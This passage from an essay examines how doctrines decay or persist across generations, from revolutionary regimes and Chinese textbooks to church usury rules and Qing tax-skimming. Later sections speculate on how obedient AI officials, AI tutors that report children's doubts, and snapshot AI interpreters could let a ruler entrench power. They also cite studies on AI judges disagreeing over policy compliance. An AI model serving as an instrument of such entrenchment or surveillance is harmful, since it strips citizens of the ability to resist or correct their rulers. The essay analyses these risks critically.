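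War seems to have created solidarity within these regimes, as desert life did within Ibn Khaldun's tribes. The evidence for that explanation is not as strong as the evidence that revolutionary regimes last, because only three regimes took the moderate path, and their leaders also had weaker shared beliefs to begin with.

Elite unity is the first of these advantages to fade. According to Levitsky and Way, the founders are usually more committed to the ideology than their successors and more inclined to feel under siege. Once they die and the threat recedes, ambition and patronage hold the elite together instead. The party's control of the army, its surveillance and the absence of rival organisations last much longer, so a revolutionary regime can lose most of its conviction and still be hard to overthrow.

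By their dates, 11 of the 20 regimes had ended by 2022. Seven of those lasted no more than about 25 years. The other four, in Yugoslavia, Albania, the Soviet Union and Mexico, lasted between 45 and 85 years, so they ended in Ibn Khaldun's second or third generation. But another seven were still in power after more than 40 years. None of the 20 has existed for 120 years, so it is too early to tell from them whether a third generation is usually the last.

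In China, the founding generation gave up much of its communist economic doctrine but remained united and ready to kill for the party. Deng Xiaoping was a veteran of the Long March, the communists' retreat across China in the 1930s, and under him the party dismantled collective farming. In 1989 he and other veterans united the leadership behind the use of force against the protesters in Tiananmen Square.

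### Believers by choice and believers by birth

Ibn Khaldun blames comfort for the heirs' weakness, while Levitsky and Way emphasize the end of danger. Selection alone might produce the same result. Joining a persecuted movement requires sacrifice, so the people who join tend to be unusually committed. Their children never had to make that choice, so on average their convictions will be closer to everyone else's, even if they grow up poor and under attack.

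The history of the kibbutzim, Israel's communal settlements, supports this explanation. The first dates from 1910. The kibbutzim's founders, mostly young immigrants from Europe, gave up private property and shared their income equally, and many kibbutzim raised children in communal houses. The economist Ran Abramitzky argues that the founders chose equality out of idealism, whereas later generations were born into it. He found that members with more education and skill, who could earn more elsewhere, were more likely to leave.

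After a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim abandoned full equality and began to pay members partly by the value of their work. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim, and those from the more ideological movement, kept full equality longer. Weaker conviction left the system vulnerable when equality became expensive, but did not end it alone.

A kibbutz member who lost faith could leave, but a revolutionary's son who doesn't believe in the doctrine of his one-party state often has nowhere better to go. His family name may also help him get a good career, so he has good reason to recite the doctrine and rise. Forbidding people to leave may help a regime keep its most talented people, but it also means that unbelievers stay and some of them are promoted.

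The sociologist Max Weber described a related change in the organisation a founder leaves behind. People obey a prophet or revolutionary leader because they believe he has extraordinary gifts. Weber called this charismatic authority. When the leader dies, his followers need a way to choose a successor, and they also want secure posts and regular incomes. So they turn his personal authority into rules and offices, which Weber called the routinisation of charisma. A Catholic priest, for example, can give a valid sacrament whatever his personal character, because the power belongs to his office.

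Routinisation lets a movement survive its founder, but it also changes who joins, because secure, salaried posts attract people who want security and a salary. Weber described a historical pattern and did not measure how often or how fast it occurs, though the shift from ideology to patronage in ageing revolutionary parties fits it well.

### Changing minds and replacing people

A society's beliefs can change because individuals change their minds, or through what sociologists call cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views grow up. In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Those figures alone don't show how much of the change came from people changing their minds and how much from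 cohort replacement.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate the two. They used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from people whom the survey had interviewed three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If someone truly changes his mind between the first and second interviews, his second answer should be the better guide to his third. If he has a settled view and merely wavers around it, his first two answers should be equally good guides. Their model is:

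expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled views, and a φ close to 1 means lasting change.

For most questions φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they had only been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change of mind. There was no evidence of lasting change on 40 percent of the measures, and on the rest it never exceeded 5 percent of the sample.

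Lasting change was more common on gay rights, however, at a time when President Obama and other prominent politicians were publicly changing their positions. Changes of party were also more lasting than changes in general political outlook, which showed no sign of lasting change after age 30.

The method misses any shift that moves the whole population in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it. It can also miss slow change, because it covers only four years. If a different 1 percent of people changed their minds for good every two years, almost a fifth would have done so after forty years. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) notes that studies following people for longer have found changes in attitudes after major life events. Conversion therefore probably matters more over a lifetime than these results suggest. But most of the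 adult population is replaced over forty years, so a regime that cannot pass its beliefs to the young will lose its believers even if no adult changes his mind.

Small elites may behave differently from the public. Most of the Chinese leaders who abandoned Mao's policies had served under him and had seen those policies fail firsthand.

### How much schooling can do

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new high school politics textbooks, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years, so students who started school only a year apart studied different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this timing to measure the books' effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces and compared those who had studied the new books with those who had studied the old ones,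 allowing for differences between provinces and between year groups.

Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets, as the government had intended. The books did not change their trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, which suggests the effect came from what the books taught about officials.

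The effects were modest, at about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 54th and 58th. Views on national identity did not change significantly, and students became, if anything, less willing to protect the environment, contrary to the government's aim. They invested less in stocks and bonds, but their political activity hardly changed.

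Cantoni and colleagues found no sign that the effects were weaker among students who had left school earlier, but even the oldest had left only a few years before. The study also compares one party-approved course with another, so it measures only the effect of revising the course. A whole childhood under the party's teaching, compared with none, could have a much larger effect.

Germany provides a longer test, because East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people, especially if they were older and had lived under communism for longer. They estimated that the difference would disappear within one to two generations.

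The gap between East and West Germans has faded more slowly than that. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) adds a survey from 2017 to those from 1997 and 2002. The surveys asked whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security for five groups, including the sick, the old and the unemployed. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say the state. The gap shrank by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years, then much more slowly. For the sick, it was still almost 10 points in 2017 and would take another 98 years to close at the recent pace.

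Individuals' views hardly converged after 2002, and most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones, which fits Kiley and Vaisey's results. Even people born after reunification were more likely to favour state provision if their parents came from the East, wherever they now lived, so families were passing on an attitude from the old regime.

Lessons at school were only one possible cause. East Germans had also lived with state jobs and state pensions, and high unemployment in the East after 1990 gave them a practical reason to want help, though it explained only part of the gap between East and West. The regime left them with a lasting belief that the state should provide for its citizens, but it could not make them loyal to the party. In 1989 hundreds of thousands of East Germans marched against a government that had controlled their schools for forty years.

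### Officials with no childhood and no heirs

An AI official could be copied or restarted from a snapshot, so it would never have to give way to a successor who had grown up in easier times. The administration would no longer go through the generational change that turned revolutionary parties into places to build a career. AI staff would also not need the salaries and secure posts that, in Weber's account, help turn a movement into a bureaucracy.

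A regime with obedient AI would need less conviction. Ibn Khaldun's rulers depended on group feeling because they needed men who would risk their lives for the dynasty, and the revolutionaries needed a long war to build a loyal army. A controller of obedient AI could have loyal enforcers without any shared struggle, even if he had inherited or bought his position. Obedient AI would therefore remove the loss of conviction among officials and enforcers as a cause of the regime's decay.

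The controllers' children would still grow up without their parents' experience. They might have even less contact with hardship than Ibn Khaldun's third generation, since machines would always do whatever they asked. In the past, heirs weakened by comfort often lost power to more determined rivals. With AI enforcers, such heirs could keep power and use it for purposes the founders would have hated. Only AI bound to a text would keep applying the doctrine after everyone had stopped believing it.

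New generations would also replace the rest of the population. A ruler with enough force might not care what his subjects believe, but a founder who wants people, and not only machines, to keep holding his ideology would have to persuade each generation. AI might help him do this.

### AI tutors

Unlike a textbook, which gives every pupil the same argument, an AI tutor can find out what a particular child doubts, answer that doubt and try again the next day. It can also report the doubt to the authorities, but that would teach sharper children to keep their doubts to themselves.

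Evidence on AI tutors so far mostly concerns ordinary school subjects. In a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard physics students learned about twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in an active-learning class, and in less time. A World Bank study (2025) found gains of about 0.3 standard deviations after a six-week programme in which Nigerian pupils used a chatbot with teachers' guidance. But results depend on the tutor's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that Turkish pupils who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had never used one.

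Soviet students could pass the compulsory course in Marxism without believing the doctrine. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested belief more directly by having almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. The conversations changed people's opinions more than a written message did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

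These trials lasted for minutes or weeks, whereas a state could give a child the same tutor for twelve years. The effect might be several times larger than that of the Chinese textbooks. But repetition may bring diminishing returns, and a tutor would still compete with parents, friends and experience. A child who is told every day that the shops are full can go and see whether they are. East German parents passed on attitudes that the state had stopped teaching, and parents who dislike a regime can pass on theirs while it teaches the opposite. To prevent that, the state would have to intervene in the home as well as tutoring children, or take children from their families.

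AI tutoring would probably reduce the loss of belief between generations, particularly belief in claims that children cannot check for themselves. It would have the least effect where the doctrine contradicts daily life. An heir could also change what the tutors teach, and they could all switch overnight. China took six years to introduce the revised textbooks across its provinces, partly because teachers needed training and new materials.

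### Successors made to agree

A regime might go further and choose its future citizens' traits. Bryan Caplan, in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, points out that political orientation is partly genetic. He suggests that a totalitarian party could use genetic tests to keep out people inclined to critical thinking and individualism, or, more ambitiously, breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. He thinks a secret sceptic rose to the top and took over in the Soviet Union, and argues that such selection would eventually make this very unlikely.

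Genes influence temperament, but they do not encode a particular political doctrine. People bred to conform would follow whatever the leadership taught, even if it reversed the old doctrine. Caplan's method might therefore protect the regime more than it protects the ideology.

William MacAskill's argument in the Forethought essay relies mainly on artificial beings. He expects most new beings after AGI arrives to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator could fill his country with AI citizens who sincerely approved of him. He would not need to watch or frighten them, so the dictatorship need not be totalitarian. Unlike Caplan's conformists, these citizens could in principle be committed to a specific doctrine, and would keep believing it if a later ruler abandoned it.

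That would also make them less useful to the later ruler, who might prefer to design replacements. Whether designed citizens protect an ideology therefore depends on who may design the next ones. Creating millions of contented machines would not make existing humans agree with the regime. It would make them a smaller share of the population, and how much that mattered would depend on whether the new beings could vote, work or fight in their place.

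Caplan thinks the danger lies in government control. If parents made the choices, he expects they would want healthier and cleverer children but differ about most other traits, as they do now. MacAskill is less reassured, because people might fix the moral views of their time in their successors even without a dictator's orders. He compares this with the physicist Max Planck's remark that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. Moral progress may depend on the same process. If every generation could make the next one agree with it, parents might pass on their disagreements for good, and no young people would be left to question a mistake the parents all shared.

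## Officials who reinterpret the doctrine

A doctrine can also change while everyone who serves it claims to be loyal. Officials have to apply it to particular cases, and over the years their interpretations can replace what the founders meant, even if nobody changes the text.

### Why a rule cannot settle its own application

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the two handicaps that Hart said affect anyone who makes rules for the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The rule-maker may never have heard of toy cars, and never had to decide whether quiet in the park mattered more than children's fun. An official who applies the rule later can learn about toy cars,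 but can't find out which aim the rule-maker ranked higher, because the rule-maker never ranked them.

Some lawmakers choose vague words on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who disagree will vote more readily for a law that each of them can read in his own way. The paper also shows that one vague rule can support opposite decisions. He, Nadeem and colleagues asked GPT-4, an AI model, to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When the model learned of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Later it let them out under the same law, because holding them longer might do more harm than good.

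Officials also have their own interests. An official who owns an orchard may rule that orchards do not count as harvest. He runs much less risk than one who refuses to collect the tax, since he can say he is applying the law. The next official can cite his ruling as a precedent.

### Mao's thought against Mao's decisions

On 7 February 1977, five months after Mao Zedong's death, China's leading party newspapers and journal published an editorial pledging that the party would uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. The pledge became known as the "Two Whatevers". The 8964 Museum, an online archive, presents it as the guiding idea of Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng.

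Nobody could have kept the pledge literally, because Mao had contradicted himself. For instance, he backed Deng Xiaoping in 1975 and helped to dismiss him a year later. Anyone who wanted to obey Mao had to first choose which of his instructions to follow.

In the usual account, which the state broadcaster CGTN repeats, the May 1978 article "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth" ended the dominance of the Two Whatevers. It was credited to a scholar at Nanjing University, but Hu Deping, whose father Hu Yaobang was one of the officials behind it, writes that it had many authors. Mao had long taught that theory must be joined to practice, so officials could reject one of his decisions and say they were following his method.

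Teiwes and Sun (2023), in *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, think this account makes the struggle too dramatic. The slogan disappeared from the press within 11 days, and the quarrel over the article mostly involved lower-ranking theorists. Teiwes and Sun agree with Torigian that Hua was not a dogmatic Maoist. By spring 1977, Deng had proposed a "comprehensive and accurate" understanding of Mao Zedong Thought, the party's name for its official doctrine, and Hua agreed. Teiwes and Sun argue that this formula allowed the leadership to justify any policy, since the leaders decided which parts of Mao were accurate. In March 1979, Deng used the same authority against the liberal theorists, telling them not to challenge party leadership or Mao Zedong Thought.

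Their account relies heavily on interviews, some conducted decades after the events, but the party has quietly dropped its old charge that Hua tried to enforce the Two Whatevers. If they are right, the slogan hardly bound anyone, and after the 1978 debate the leaders went on deciding what the doctrine meant instead of testing it against evidence.

Mao's successors still had to explain the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign he launched in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the party. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981) condemned the campaign but preserved Mao's standing as founder. It defined Mao Zedong Thought as the product of the whole party's struggle to apply Marxism-Leninism to Chinese conditions. By that definition, Mao's own reasons for the Cultural Revolution were "obviously inconsistent with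 the system of Mao Zedong Thought". According to the resolution, Mao had only "imagined that his theory and practice were Marxist". The committee added that the works of Marx, Engels, Lenin and Stalin offered no "ready-made answers".

Deng supervised the drafting of the party's 1981 resolution on its history, so the change came from the top. But he needed theorists who could make a reversal look like loyalty. An editorial note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981) names Hu Qiaomu, who had once been Mao's secretary, as head of the drafting group. The party upheld its rejection of the Cultural Revolution when it issued another resolution on its history in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was a catastrophe and Mao was responsible*.

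The party's next major reversal was to admit capitalists. In 1989 it had barred owners of private businesses from joining. In 2001 its leader, Jiang Zemin, proposed letting them in, and the following year the party changed its constitution to allow it. He justified this with the Three Represents, which held that the party should represent advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of most of the people. Marx had taught that productive forces drive history, and private firms were among the most productive in China in 2001. Although the party had been founded to end capitalism, its theorists could link each change in doctrine to the one before.

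### How the Catholic Church came to allow interest

The medieval church forbade a lender to take back more than he had lent. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council barred notorious usurers from communion and Christian burial. The Council of Vienne (1311–1312) ordered the church to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly insisted that usury was not a sin. Yet the church's 1917 code of law allowed lenders to charge the legal rate of interest. The legal historian John T. Noonan traced much of this change in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957).

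The ban on usury applied to profit from the loan itself. Theologians accepted that a lender could ask for compensation if lending the money caused him a loss and, more hesitantly, if it kept him from making a profit by investing elsewhere. Few lenders could claim this lost profit when there was little to invest in, but as trade grew almost any lender could.

Merchants also built a loan out of three contracts that the church allowed individually. An investor joined a partnership, paid his partner to insure him against loss, and sold his uncertain share of the profits for a smaller fixed sum. Together, the contracts gave him a safe return of about 5 percent. Pope Sixtus V condemned such arrangements in 1586, but some theologians continued to defend them.

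In 1745 Benedict XIV restated the ban on usury, but he accepted that other circumstances could justify a payment. By the 1830s Rome was telling confessors not to trouble people who took moderate legal interest, as long as those people would obey any later ruling. The 1917 code of canon law set a general rule that favoured lenders.

Noonan described the outcome in two ways, both of which fit the events. In 1957 he concluded that the dogma, narrowly stated, was the same as in 1200. It was still a sin to profit from a loan without a just title, but the list of just titles had grown. Decades later he counted usury among the subjects on which the church's moral teaching had changed.

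The best-known defence of such changes is John Henry Newman's *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845). Newman argued that a living idea has to develop, and he proposed seven tests for telling true development from corruption. They include whether the idea keeps its principles, whether the new teaching follows logically from the old, and whether it protects what came before. A defender of the church could say that it had always condemned charging for nothing. On this view, the same principle came to allow interest once lenders were giving up a profit by lending, because the interest made up for that loss.

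This is a serious reply, since a fixed rule can require different conduct when the facts change. But Newman's tests leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. He thought a developing doctrine needed an infallible authority to judge its developments, which means the institution whose changes are in question would decide whether they are legitimate.

Another test is whether a rule still stops people from doing something they want to do. By the early twentieth century, the Catholic Church had still not withdrawn its ban on usury, but the ban rarely stopped a Catholic banker from charging the market rate.

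### Formulas that lost their meaning

In the late Soviet Union, the wording of the doctrine became fixed and gradually lost its meaning. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, describes this in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005). While Stalin lived, he publicly decided what counted as correct Marxist language, and he even corrected the country's linguists. After his death nobody had that authority, so officials who had to write speeches found it safest to copy phrases the party had already approved.

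By the 1970s, officials built speeches largely from standard blocks of text that could go in almost any order. Local secretaries of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, made new speeches out of their predecessors' speeches. Members voted for resolutions they had not listened to. The vote showed that the meeting had been held properly, which left everyone free to do other things.

Yurchak does not think these people were simply cynics, because many of them cared about equality, education and helping others, and thought of these as socialist values. Some secretaries rushed through the rituals to make time for work they considered worthwhile. His evidence comes mainly from the interviews, letters and diaries of educated city people, so it cannot show how common this attitude was. But he argues that this attitude helps explain why the collapse surprised people yet seemed natural once it began.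 When Gorbachev invited people to ask what the formulas meant, the habit of repeating them soon broke down.

### Would AI officials read the same rule alike?

Obedient AI officials would remove reinterpretation that serves officials' private interests. They would have no property or rich patrons to protect, and nobody could bribe or frighten them into a convenient reading of the doctrine. They would also have no need to hide behind safe phrases, unless their controller rewarded them for it. But they would still have to interpret the doctrine's general wording when applying it to new cases.

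Researchers have tested how consistently AI models do this. Several companies write long documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in these documents by generating more than 400,000 requests in which two good principles conflicted. For part of the study, they asked three leading models to judge whether answers complied with the document written by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

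Across 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. By chance alone, they would have agreed about half the time. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the three judges scored 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science course for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the course because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because the omissions made it unreliable. The document did not specify whether leaving out a truth counts as inaccuracy, and neither judge had misread it.

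These requests were meant to be difficult, but models also disagree about ordinary conversations. He et al. took 56 rules from an early constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had five smaller models apply them to real exchanges with a chatbot. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The models disagreed in over 85 percent of cases when applying a rule that answers should show a desire only for humanity's benefit.

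*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 simulated return requests, deliberately chosen as cases that Amazon's returns policy left open. The policy accepts items in "unused condition" but doesn't settle what that means for every item. The models could choose among outcomes such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of cases. Human annotators also disagreed about the cases.

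Much of this disagreement would remain if every official were the same model. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers a given principle favoured. Different models agreed 73 percent of the time, but repeated runs of a single model agreed only 81 percent of the time. In the returns experiment, repeated runs of one model agreed between 29 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the model.

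Newer models judge compliance very well when the rule and the facts are clear. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon judged whether AI systems had broken a policy. Their majority verdict was correct for every clear violation and 98 percent of harmless decisions, but only 85 percent of uncertain ones. Judging compliance with a customer-service policy was harder in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), where no automated judge matched the human verdicts more often than a program that always answered "compliant" would have. The humans agreed with one another only 65 to 74 percent of the time, so the policy itself was probably part of the problem.

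A regime could reduce these differences by writing more detailed rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that on ordinary posts, detailed rules raised agreement between most pairs of models, while adding only the reasons behind the rules made little difference. A study by He and colleagues found that giving every model the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, usually helped too.

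But a regime would first have to know which rules needed more detail, and models disagree about that too. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had several models sort legal clauses into those a program could check mechanically and those requiring judgement. The models disagreed about 65 percent of the clauses they considered from the European Union's AI Act.

A ruler could also run a single model everywhere and remove most of the randomness from its answers. Every province would then get the same reading of the doctrine, which no human civil service has ever managed. If that reading was wrong, no dissenting official would draw attention to it. Disagreement can be a useful warning, and a ruler who made all his officials identical would lose it. Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models and found that all five broke the company's rules in 9.7 percent of the cases where the models disagreed most,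 and in 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least. They traced many of these failures to contradictions in the rules.

### Copying a copy, or consulting the original

If each generation of officials passes on the doctrine's meaning correctly with probability 0.98, and a lost meaning never comes back, the chance that it survives thirty handovers is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 0.55. At 25 years each, thirty handovers take 750 years, roughly the time between the council of 1179 and the church's code of 1917.

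If each generation instead consults an unchanged original and misunderstands it with probability 0.02, the thirtieth generation has only a 2 percent risk of error, because it does not inherit the mistakes of the other twenty-nine. The chance that at least one of the thirty misunderstands it is still 45 percent, but each mistake can end with the generation that made it.

Churches and parties have always had their original texts in books. The books preserved the words, but each generation learned how to interpret them from the one before. The Soviet Union had accurate editions of Lenin, but a Komsomol secretary still had to work out what a phrase in them required him to do, and digital error correction would not have helped him. A snapshot of an AI interpreter would preserve a way of interpreting the text as well as the text itself.

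### Restarting the original interpreter

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes restarting such a snapshot for each hard case and telling it only what it needs to know to judge that case. The systems doing the daily work would try to do whatever this slower procedure would recommend. William MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, compares the procedure to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means.

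Anyone who called up the founders' ghosts to interpret the US constitution would have to decide which founder to believe, and at what point in his life. In 1791, three years after the states ratified the constitution, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison argued that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed the law that created the second national bank. A snapshot would settle this by fixing one interpreter at one moment, but the founders would have to agree on the snapshot in advance.

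Leaving aside any change in the systems' own goals, restarting the original should greatly weaken the slow drift from one generation to the next. It would help less with situations the original had never met. For example, a snapshot of a churchman from 1179 would need someone to explain inflation, banks and stock markets before it could rule on savings accounts, and its answer might depend on the explanation. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting several copies, briefing each differently and letting them discuss the case. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others.

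If the copies still disagreed, the institution would know that the original values gave no clear answer. The paper suggests that a cautious institution could then settle for a poor but safe compromise and keep such questions away from its systems in future. In the extreme, it could protect the ideology by stopping philosophical enquiry, or even technological progress, so that no case arose that the founders could not have judged.

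Even a unanimous answer might not be what the founders meant. If they never decided between quiet and children's fun, the snapshot's answer would be a new law issued in their name. That could still be useful to a regime, since everyone would have a single ruling to follow.

The way someone describes the case could also change the snapshot's answer. If a merchant presented a partnership, an insurance policy and a sale, the snapshot might approve all three, but it might condemn the same deal if an opponent described it as a loan at 5 percent.

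Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested something similar by rewording the policy instead of the case. They asked AI models to judge whether other AI systems had behaved safely, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. With four small models, this reversed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the question with the same wording. Moving an exception elsewhere in the text often had the largest effect. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, reversed no more verdicts after rewording than after repetition, so better interpreters may be less affected by changes of wording.

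But no interpreter can take account of a fact that nobody tells it. Courts deal with this by hearing both sides, and a regime could let rival advocates, or AI investigators, brief separate copies of the interpreter. Going with the majority of copies would help only if their errors were independent. If three copies each independently had a 2 percent chance of error, the majority would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. But three identical copies that read the same misleading report would probably all make the same mistake.

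Finally, **the controllers may want to reinterpret the doctrine**. They could avoid asking the snapshot, or vary the briefing until it gave the answer they wanted. They could train a different system and call it the original, though anyone allowed to check the stored file against a published digital fingerprint could detect the switch. They could also declare that the founder had misunderstood his own doctrine, as the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee did with Mao in 1981.

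Controllers often have good reasons to revise a text. Anthropic's first constitution for its models, from 2022, had fewer than 350 words, which the company chose rather casually for research. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the two much fuller versions that followed in 2023 and 2026. A company that learns from its mistakes will want to keep the power to revise its text, and so will most rulers.

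However, a snapshot could embarrass a ruler even if it had no authority over anyone. In 1981 no one could ask Mao whether the party had understood him. If opponents of the resolution had owned a copy of a faithful snapshot, they could have asked it and published the answer. So a ruler who planned to change the doctrine would want to destroy the original or be the only person with access to it.

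## Officials who steal and misreport, and rulers who do not know

Some officials keep part of the taxes they collect or report nonexistent harvests, and rely on the ruler not finding out, whereas officials who reinterpret a doctrine usually do so openly. Economists call this kind of deception a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who has his own interests and knows more than the principal about what he is doing. A ruler can send inspectors, but someone then has to check their work too.

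### Taxes and distance in imperial China

The emperors of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) governed through about 1,500 county magistrates, most of them far from Beijing. When rebels took the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to travel the 1,000 kilometres to the court. The court knew how much tax each county owed but could not track every household. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011) describes how a magistrate could add a tiny amount to every bill, which few people would notice or think worth a complaint. Some surcharges were legitimate, because collecting taxes cost money and the cost varied by region. The court therefore had trouble telling a thief from an official who had adapted to local conditions.

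In Sng's model, an official chooses how large a surcharge to keep for himself. A larger one brings in more money but makes punishment more likely, so he stops where the extra risk outweighs the extra gain. The weaker the supervision, the more he takes. The ruler, meanwhile, has to prevent a revolt:

tax rate + surcharge ≤ the most that peasants will bear

Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than 30 percent of their income. If officials take 10 percent, the ruler can take 20. If officials in a distant province take 15, he can take only 15 there. Peasants pay the same in both places, but the state gets less from the distant province. Economic growth can make this worse, because there is more to steal. Past a certain point in the model, further growth reduces the ruler's revenue.

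Sng tested this with records from about 1820, measuring each prefecture's distance from Beijing largely along the imperial post roads. Prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per head, even after he allowed for population density, and had fewer counties for their area. Distance from Kaifeng and Nanjing, two earlier capitals, had no clear effect on the number of counties, so the Qing probably had not just inherited the pattern.

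The state also weakened. Its revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685, but only 2.3 percent in 1848. By one estimate that Sng cites, an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century made 30,000 taels of silver a year illegally, at least twelve times his legal pay. At that rate, magistrates together would have taken more silver than reached the treasury.

These results fit the theory, but they do not show directly that officials stole more in distant provinces. Taxes may also have been lower there because moving silver and grain from remote places was expensive. Revenue fell partly because the state had fixed the land tax in silver while prices rose, and the Kangxi emperor had promised in 1712 never to raise the head tax quotas. His successors may have kept taxes low out of respect for that promise as well as fear of revolt. Sng and Moriguchi's comparison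 with Japan gives the theory some further support. They found that Japan's government, which ruled a much smaller country, taxed more per head and provided more local public goods, and that its revenue grew with its population.

### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into industry. Mao promoted officials who shared his optimism and purged some who urged caution, so local officials competed to report enormous harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat crop of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice crop of about 450 tonnes per hectare, about sixty times what Chinese farmers harvest today.

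*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that reported their total harvest for 1958, and all of them exaggerated. Jilin overstated its output least, by 13 percent, while Sichuan overstated its output by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent. The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was false. But in November, even after allowing for exaggeration, the vice premier in charge of agriculture estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million, when the true figure was about 200 million.

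Mao believed that China had too much grain and proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent in 1959. Output fell by 15 percent that year, yet the state took more grain from the peasants than before and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Nationwide relief began only in 1961.

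Beijing had no independent way to check the reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claims of miraculous harvests, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but keep the real figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

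No record shows what each level of government knew, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what each did with the grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. In 1959 provincial officials were already selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government did not systematically spare the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

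This shows that Beijing failed to respond, but Beijing may have known about the famine and chosen not to act. Fan and colleagues argue that it would have responded had it known, because the state's demands for grain followed local harvests in all the other years from 1954 to 1962, and because mass starvation threatened Mao's position. The historian Frank Dikötter believes the leaders had enough warning and pressed on anyway. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, but the officials who sent them later said they had solved the problem. The leaders probably knew that something was wrong but not how bad it was.

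Mao was partly responsible for that ignorance. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him criticising the campaign and the false reports, and Mao purged him. Local officials saw what happened to Peng and kept exaggerating. By late 1960 Mao trusted his colleagues so little that he asked his bodyguards to visit their own home villages and tell him what they saw.

### How Soviet officials took what they managed

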